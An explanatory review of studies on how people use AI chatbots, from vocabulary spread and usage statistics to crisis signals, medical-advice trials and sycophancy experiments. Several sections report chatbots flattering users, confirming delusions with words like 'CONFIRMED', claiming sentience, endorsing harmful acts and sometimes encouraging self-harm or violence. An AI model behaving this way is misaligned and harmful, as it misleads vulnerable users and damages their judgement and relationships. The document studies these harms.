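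Strong feelings are easier to see on a forum than in usage data. Dai and colleagues found that in the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the posts complaining about the change involved emotional support or attachment. Yet Chatterji and colleagues estimated that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned such subjects. Both figures can be right, because a small group of users may care far more than everyone else about losing a model. Forum posts show what these users object to, but not how many of them there are.

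The people posting can also change from one week to the next. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, posts about its models in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' comparison jumped from 119 to 2,253. The posts also became much more negative, mostly because newcomers couldn't reach the overloaded service. Few of the people who complained afterwards could have been among those posting before, so the figures don't show anyone changing their mind.

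### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research that traces the overuse to the stage of training in which people rate a model's replies. The words soon became more common in scientific writing. In scientific abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, according to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024).

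That is mainly evidence that scientists use chatbots to write. The same review cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added in 2024 to PubMed, a database of medical research. A scientist can paste in "delves" without ever saying it, so researchers turned to unscripted speech.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts recorded before and after 2022. Of 20 words that chatbots favour, 14 became more common, while 87 synonyms such as "explore" showed no overall change. Only five of the 14 increases were statistically significant. "Delve" was not among the five, but "align" was, and it is also a technical term in discussions of AI. The mix of podcasts also changed, with Lex Fridman's programme rising from about 21% of the words in the earlier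 period to 31% in the later one. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the increase.

Words can come into fashion without ChatGPT, and it may have favoured some that were already spreading. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to separate ChatGPT's influence from such trends, and they have since extended their data to April 2026. They used 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classified as spontaneous conversation. For each word ChatGPT favours, they combined words it neither favours nor avoids into a blend whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. They used the blend's later path to estimate how use of the favoured word would have changed without ChatGPT.

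Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common on science and technology podcasts than this estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 increased. The researchers also repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date and found no such rise, although a trend that was already under way should have produced one.

In a follow-up experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one randomly chosen word from each pair of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, so chatbots don't appear to be unusually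 influential in a single conversation, but one chatbot can talk to millions of people at once.

Together, the results are good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people speak. They don't show that any particular podcaster learned "delve" from a chatbot, since the podcaster could have picked it up from an AI-edited article or another guest. Once a chatbot has introduced a word, people may spread it further by copying each other.

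A word can also fall out of fashion. By early 2026, use of "delve" on science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the estimate. Newer models used it less, and many people had learned to see it as a sign of AI writing. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained elevated.

### Similar answers and similar thoughts

Different models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers called time a river or a weaver. Their paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), is the source of the time metaphors that Ghosh and colleagues cite. They also found strong similarities in responses to other open-ended requests, both among one model's repeated answers and between different models.

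Nobody has shown with this kind of evidence that similar chatbot answers make people think alike. Jiang and colleagues compared the models' answers, and Yakura and colleagues, who raise the concern, measured people's vocabulary. Two people who both say "delve" can still hold different opinions. A chatbot that agrees with everyone may even move people's views further apart, as it did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

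A proper test would randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot for some months, then ask both groups for ideas without its help and compare how varied their ideas are. People who noticed "delve" could stop saying it, but a borrowed idea would be harder to spot because each user can put it in different words.

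## What records of real conversations show

Most chatbot users never post on a forum, but every message they type passes through the provider's computers. Most large studies of these messages come from OpenAI and Anthropic, because outsiders can't draw a representative sample of private chats.

### Counting conversations without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies conversations without its staff reading them. A language model notes a few things about each conversation in a sample, such as its topic, leaving out private details. Software groups the conversations with similar topics. The model then writes a title and summary for each group, and an automatic check removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see only the summaries and the totals.

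Anthropic also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, because a summary of three people's chats might identify them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. But recognising a request for help with a spreadsheet is much easier than recognising a veiled reference to suicide, so this result is weak evidence that the system would be accurate in studies of distress.

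OpenAI follows similar principles. Chatterji and colleagues ran some of their analysis in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University. For its regular statistics, OpenAI (2026) adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can use them to identify an individual. It also leaves out users who gave an age under 18 and those who refused to let the company train models on their chats.

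These protections limit the research. Analysts can't open a puzzling conversation to check whether the classifier labeled it correctly, and the totals exclude teenagers, many of whom use AI for companionship. The provider also decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies face competitive pressure to withhold usage data even when publishing it would serve the public.

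### What people use ChatGPT for

The main source on everyday use is still the September 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, they randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. A model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

| Topic | Share of messages |
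|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and fitness | 28.3% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% |

The first three topics make up nearly 80% of use. Tutoring and teaching alone account for about a tenth of all messages. In more than half of the writing messages, people ask ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text they already have.

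Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled, while non-work messages grew eightfold. Most of the shift came from existing users, who devoted a larger share of their messages to personal matters the longer they stayed.

OpenAI has since begun publishing regular updates. The share of work messages kept falling through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, the same three topics lead, though 7.8% of messages now involve images or other media. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage themselves. People who have moved their work to a company account or to Codex are no longer counted, which may explain part of the decline in work messages.

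### Why surveys find more emotional use

Surveys suggest that emotional use is far higher than 1.9%. One in ten Americans told Pew that they ask chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites another survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health.

Much of the gap arises because surveys count people, while studies of chat logs count messages. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages a week, and 100 of them use 10 of those messages to talk about their feelings. A survey would find that 10% of people use the chatbot for emotional support. A classifier would find 1,000 emotional messages out of 50,000, or 2%. Surveys also cover a longer period, so someone who confided in ChatGPT once last winter may still answer yes.

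The choice of categories probably widens the gap. Chatterji and colleagues gave each message a single topic, so a request to reword an apology to an estranged sister may count as writing. When they sorted messages by purpose, 49% were requests for information or advice, 40% were requests to do a task and 11% were "expressing", according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The last group includes play and exploration as well as personal reflection, so it doesn't measure emotional use either.

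Other studies count whole conversations. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional. The *Washington Post* put the figure at about 10% for 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through public links. Gizmodo suggests that the higher figure may be due to differences in method, or that people who share chats are unusual. People may also be more likely to share moving or strange conversations than routine ones.

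Even 1.9% of the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT users were sending each day in mid-2025 would be more than 47 million.

### How concentrated emotional use is

Averages also hide how much of the emotional use comes from a few people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations for OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote 25 classifiers for emotional content. Five broad ones tested for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem concerns and possible dependence. If any of these gave a positive result, narrower ones checked, for example, whether the user was seeking support or ChatGPT had used a pet name.

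The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected more emotion there. In a preliminary comparison of almost 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones.

The main analysis compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages. Power users set off every classifier more often, and some more than twice as often. But most power users still rarely had emotional conversations. Of about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most set off a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations. Emotional signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

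Very heavy use alone is a poor indicator of emotional use. A language learner who practises aloud for an hour a day could qualify as a power user without ever mentioning their feelings.

Phang and colleagues also offered users a short survey and received 4,076 responses. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did had more emotional conversations according to the classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers were measuring something real. But this check covered only about 400 people, all of whom had volunteered to answer.

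When the researchers followed power users over time, the emotional signs mostly held steady or declined, but they kept increasing in a small group. The cause isn't clear from the records. ChatGPT may have drawn these people in, or they may have been going through something the company didn't know about, such as a divorce.

### Signs of crisis among a billion users

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for much rarer and more serious signs, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

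| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The first figure for suicide counts only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also counts messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

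If OpenAI's 2025 rates still held for today's 1.2 billion weekly users, 1.8 million people (0.15%) would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The same number, including some of the same people, would show signs of heightened attachment, and 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The true numbers may be quite different by now, because OpenAI has since changed its models and had warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed.

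The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused these crises. In any group of more than a billion people, some will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and OpenAI published no comparison with people who don't use chatbots. Writing to ChatGPT may have helped some of these people. But so many people in severe distress use it that even rare failures to respond well could affect thousands of them.

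The estimates also depend heavily on the classifier's errors, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when a sign is this rare. If 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, really show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that catches 90% of true cases will find 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, it will add about 999 false alarms. Only 630 of its 1,629 flags, or about 39%, will be correct.

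Counting every flag as a real case would put the share of users showing these signs at 0.16%, more than twice the true share. If the false-alarm rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and about 86% of the flags would be right, even if the classifier found no more real cases.

OpenAI's own method must be more accurate than the one in this example, or the company must have corrected its count, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would by itself produce more flags than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. But the company did not publish its classifier's error rates with the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimates may be. The true share could also be higher, since Moore and colleagues point out that people use many euphemisms for suicide, which automatic tools may miss.

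### Conversations that could lead users astray

OpenAI's estimates concern the user's state, while *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how the conversation might affect the user. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, applied *Clio*'s methods to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk, which they call "disempowerment potential".

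| Risk | Meaning | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values | The user lets it decide many things across different parts of life |

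They measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. The definition does not treat all reliance as harmful. For example, it excludes losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting a satellite navigator.

A smaller model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, the smaller model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

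That second test is lenient, because on a four-level scale a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Both models were also versions of Claude, so they may have shared some weaknesses with the chatbot they were assessing.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two risks was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The similarity between the 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania is a coincidence, because the first is a share of conversations in which Claude could mislead someone and the second is a share of users who may be ill.

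The risk varied widely with the subject of the conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations. The risk for someone who consults Claude about a marriage is therefore much higher than the overall average.

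When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by endorsing what users already believed, and less often by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were stalking them. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as evidence. In most of the groups analysed, the risk grew as the conversation went on, much as Chandra and colleagues' simulation would predict.

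Possible distortions most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. Claude sometimes labelled people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account. In another group of conversations, it wrote users' romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, adding emojis and telling users how many hours to wait before sending.

Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user appeared to have acted against their own values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and say so.

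Among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on such ratings could therefore add to the risk, as OpenAI found with its over-agreeable update. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a chatbot.

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model, because the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed. They also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not track how a person's reliance built up over months.

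### Logs from people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues could follow people for months because users or their families handed over the logs. The logs from the 19 participants hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and appear to be the same ones that Mehta and colleagues searched for mutual influence. Some participants responded to an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half contained discussions of whether AI is sentient.

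After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing a kind of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score how well each message fitted each code, with the three previous messages as context.

| Kind of message | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
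| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy. That total includes messages that summarised what the user had said to show understanding, as a good listener might. The messages behind the 37.5% figure are more worrying. In one, the chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions.

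In a check of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another only slightly better than they did with Gemini. Because suicidal and violent thoughts are serious, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for either. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. More than a third of the flags for violence were wrong, because such messages were rare even in logs from people in severe trouble.

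The chatbots responded inconsistently to these messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged them in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and a third. The number of cases is small, and a few users could account for many of them.

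After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Such messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a chatbot are also more likely to write them.

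The rates in these logs can't show how common such experiences are, or what caused them. The researchers recruited people who said they had been harmed and left out logs with no sign of delusions, so delusions were bound to be common in the remaining logs. They did not apply the same codes to the chats of heavy users who had come to no harm. If chatbots also tell those users that their ideas are momentous in 37.5% of messages, flattery alone can't explain why some people became deluded and others didn't. Jared Moore, the study's lead author, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

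Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, now an old model. But *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from 18 users' transcripts, found that newer chatbots show the same kinds of behaviour.

Moore and colleagues want chatbot companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases where nobody reported harm. Researchers could then compare people who developed delusions with others who used the same chatbot just as heavily but did not. Only the companies have enough records for that comparison.

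## Experiments on advice and decisions

Chat records show what people ask a chatbot, but not what they would have believed or done without it. Randomised experiments are better suited to that question, and three large ones cover medical symptoms, everyday personal problems and quarrels with other people.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in a written scenario. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema with friends. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants did up to two scenarios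 each, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users succeeded in about a third of cases, the control group succeeded in about 47%.

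Using a chatbot made no significant difference to whether people chose the right course of action. Across all groups, people chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time. They were much better at naming conditions than at deciding what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance.

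Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see how often each chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in their replies to participants than when they were given the full scenario. Participants named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models did in those replies.

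Much of the first loss came from what people typed. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, since patients often don't know which ones matter.

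The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss happened because people couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their lists were little better than random picks from the chatbots' suggestions. This complicates Ghosh and colleagues' proposal that chatbots should offer several perspectives, because a list of possibilities helps only if the user has some way to choose between them.

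The usual safety tests would have missed this. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

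The participants were not ill, however. A person with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff if the chatbot asks, while a participant could only look for the answer in the text. Fear or pain might also make people describe their symptoms more or less carefully. The scenarios may have favoured the control group, because they covered common conditions that people might recognise without help. A chatbot might be more useful for a rare disease.

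### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a 2026 model and measured what users concluded. Two Google studies with real patients come closest, but both measured the AI's conclusions rather than the patients'.

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, recruited Fitbit app users and analysed conversations with 13,917 of them about their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as consumer chatbots normally do. The other four asked follow-up questions before settling on a list of possible diagnoses, or while refining one. A list counted as accurate if its first five entries included the diagnosis the user had received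 from a clinician. By this measure, the four versions that asked follow-up questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. Whether the chatbot worked through the standard questions taught in medical schools or chose its own made no significant difference.

This suggests that better interviewing can recover much of the first loss. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those that doctors wrote after reading the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't ask questions. But fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's list, and the study didn't test whether users understood the list or acted sensibly on it.

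In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic talked to AMIE, a medical system built on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent doctors rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, but judged the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one.

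That is encouraging for a chatbot that prepares a patient to see a doctor. It is less informative about someone deciding alone whether to go to hospital. The clinic had screened out emergencies, the study excluded mental health problems, and the supervising doctor corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. The study also had no control group.

General-purpose models have improved on medical questions too. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but no patients took part. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency of a case and made major safety errors, particularly in the most dangerous scenarios.

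*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains why such tests may still overstate the models' ability. The tests start with a case that someone has already put into words, whereas a doctor starts with a patient's vague complaint and perhaps a mistaken theory about its cause. Companies have little excuse for leaving out the interview, since users seem to like it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary Google model with a version that asked for context, and preferred the version that asked. The first half of the gap therefore looks fixable, and may already have narrowed in products that ask questions. There is no comparable evidence for the second half, where people have to recognise the right answer among several.

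### How readily people follow personal advice

Bean's participants often did not follow correct suggestions, but people seem much more willing to act on advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 UK adults for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their subject. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal problem in that area, and the rest to a conversation about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, they asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

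Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions, but only adding personal details about the user, such as age and answers to questions about the problem, reliably affected the result. It raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the chatbot had only a questionnaire, while a commercial product may remember months of conversation.

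People followed serious advice almost as readily as trivial advice. A language model rated each piece of advice by how much it mattered, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Participants reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes, and the differences between levels were too small to be reliable. Of the people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

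Luettgau and colleagues suspect that users misjudge when they can rely on a chatbot. They would be misjudging if the advice was worse when the stakes were higher, but the study didn't find that harmful advice was more common in those cases. Most of the problems were also fairly ordinary, so even the "very high" stakes group contained few decisions that could ruin a life.

The researchers had only the participants' word that they had followed the advice. People may misremember, or give the answer they think the researchers want. Many chatbot suggestions are also easy to follow once. Someone who was told to sleep more and went to bed early one night could truthfully say yes. So could someone who was already planning to apply for a job when the chatbot suggested it. People readily say yes even when little is at stake, as 59.5% of the hobby group did. The 16-point difference between the groups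 is better evidence of an effect than the 75.6%, but people who discussed a problem also received more suggestions, and so had more chances to follow one.

Discussing a problem brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with discussing a hobby. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvement than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people already motivated to change both followed the advice and felt better.

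Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the study can't show whether either conversation was better than none, or whether a friend's advice would have helped more. It also provides little evidence about unfiltered chatbots, because a second program checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

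### How often chatbots take the user's side

Advice can also do harm by confirming what the user already wants to believe. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done or planned to do.

| Test | Human approval | Average model approval |
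|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 48 points higher |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | Not measured | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as the models affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since a percentage increase from the zero in the second row is undefined.

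The models' approval rates also need careful reading, because in the first and third tests the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. An approval rate of 47% among those 1,432 replies means the model openly endorsed about one in ten of all the harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues report that models still approved far more often than humans under different ways of counting the other replies.

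The Reddit test is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The models had to judge each writer guilty or not guilty, and readers had found every writer in the set guilty. Random guessing would have sided with the writer half the time, and the models did so at almost the same rate. The comparison on personal advice is more convincing because humans had approved of some of the actions there and disapproved of others.

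### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit, in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

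After the live conversation, people whose chatbot had taken their side believed more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, than people whose chatbot had not. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, by 0.49 points. Both effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. In those messages, 75% of participants who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

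A warm, human tone made no difference to either judgement. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made no difference either, although they trusted the reply more when they believed this. The replies that took the user's side mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

The design's main weakness is that it compared an approving chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral version. The 1.04-point difference could come from the approving chatbot making people more certain, from the critical one making them doubt themselves, or from both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, with 1,099 people. After a single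 conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. This study measured slightly different things, so it doesn't overturn the first, but it suggests that a good part of the effect may have come from the critical chatbot.

A critical chatbot can also be wrong. In the live conversations, nobody had judged who was at fault, and the chatbot had only one side of the story. Some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for. The experiment shows that a chatbot can sway people's view of their own quarrels, whether it sides with them or criticises them. It doesn't show whether participants later apologised or how long the effect lasted.

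### Why people prefer the chatbot that agrees

In the live experiment, people rated the agreeable chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality. They also had more trust in its ability and honesty, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

Cheng and colleagues explain this partly by the pleasure of being told that one is a good person. They also cite earlier research in which people judged an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour. But participants didn't generally think they were being flattered. Many called their chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot used these words about as often as the others. A user who believes she acted reasonably will naturally see a reply that agrees with her as accurate, and she would have to doubt herself before she doubted it.

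This creates a problem for any company that trains its models on users' ratings. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to leave his sister out of a family dinner. He rates a reply that says he was setting a healthy boundary higher than one that asks how she felt. Training on such ratings makes the chatbot produce more replies like the first. His sister might have rated the replies the other way round, but she never sees them. The ratings measure how the user feels at the end of the conversation, so they miss the harm that bad advice does later, some of it to other people.

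Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users gave risky conversations with Claude more thumbs-up than average. An earlier Anthropic paper, quoted by Fortune (2026), also found that sycophancy is general among AI assistants and probably due in part to human preferences. None of the companies whose models Cheng and colleagues tested commented directly on the study to Fortune.

People object to some kinds of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who found a chatbot obsequious were less inclined to use it, while those who found it enthusiastic were more inclined. Their willingness to use it barely depended on how uncritically they thought it agreed. Training on user ratings might therefore remove the fawning language that users recognise but leave the uncritical agreement that they mistake for good judgement.

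Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,800 people, most of whom saw a banner while talking to a chatbot about a personal dispute. The banner said that the chatbot was an AI, that it was sycophantic, or that its sycophancy could harm them. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how it affected their view of the dispute. A warning did help the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' study, but that user revised her beliefs perfectly in response to it.

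### Tutoring and the loss of practice

The strongest evidence that chatbots can benefit people comes from teaching, where researchers can test what someone has learned. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course. Each of the 194 students studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, in random order. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and usually in less time.

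Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor worked from solutions the teachers had written out and followed their instructions to guide students through one step at a time. The students were also unusually able, had only two lessons, and took a test soon after each. The result shows what a carefully designed tutor can do over a short period, and can't be assumed to apply to a teenager who pastes homework into ChatGPT.

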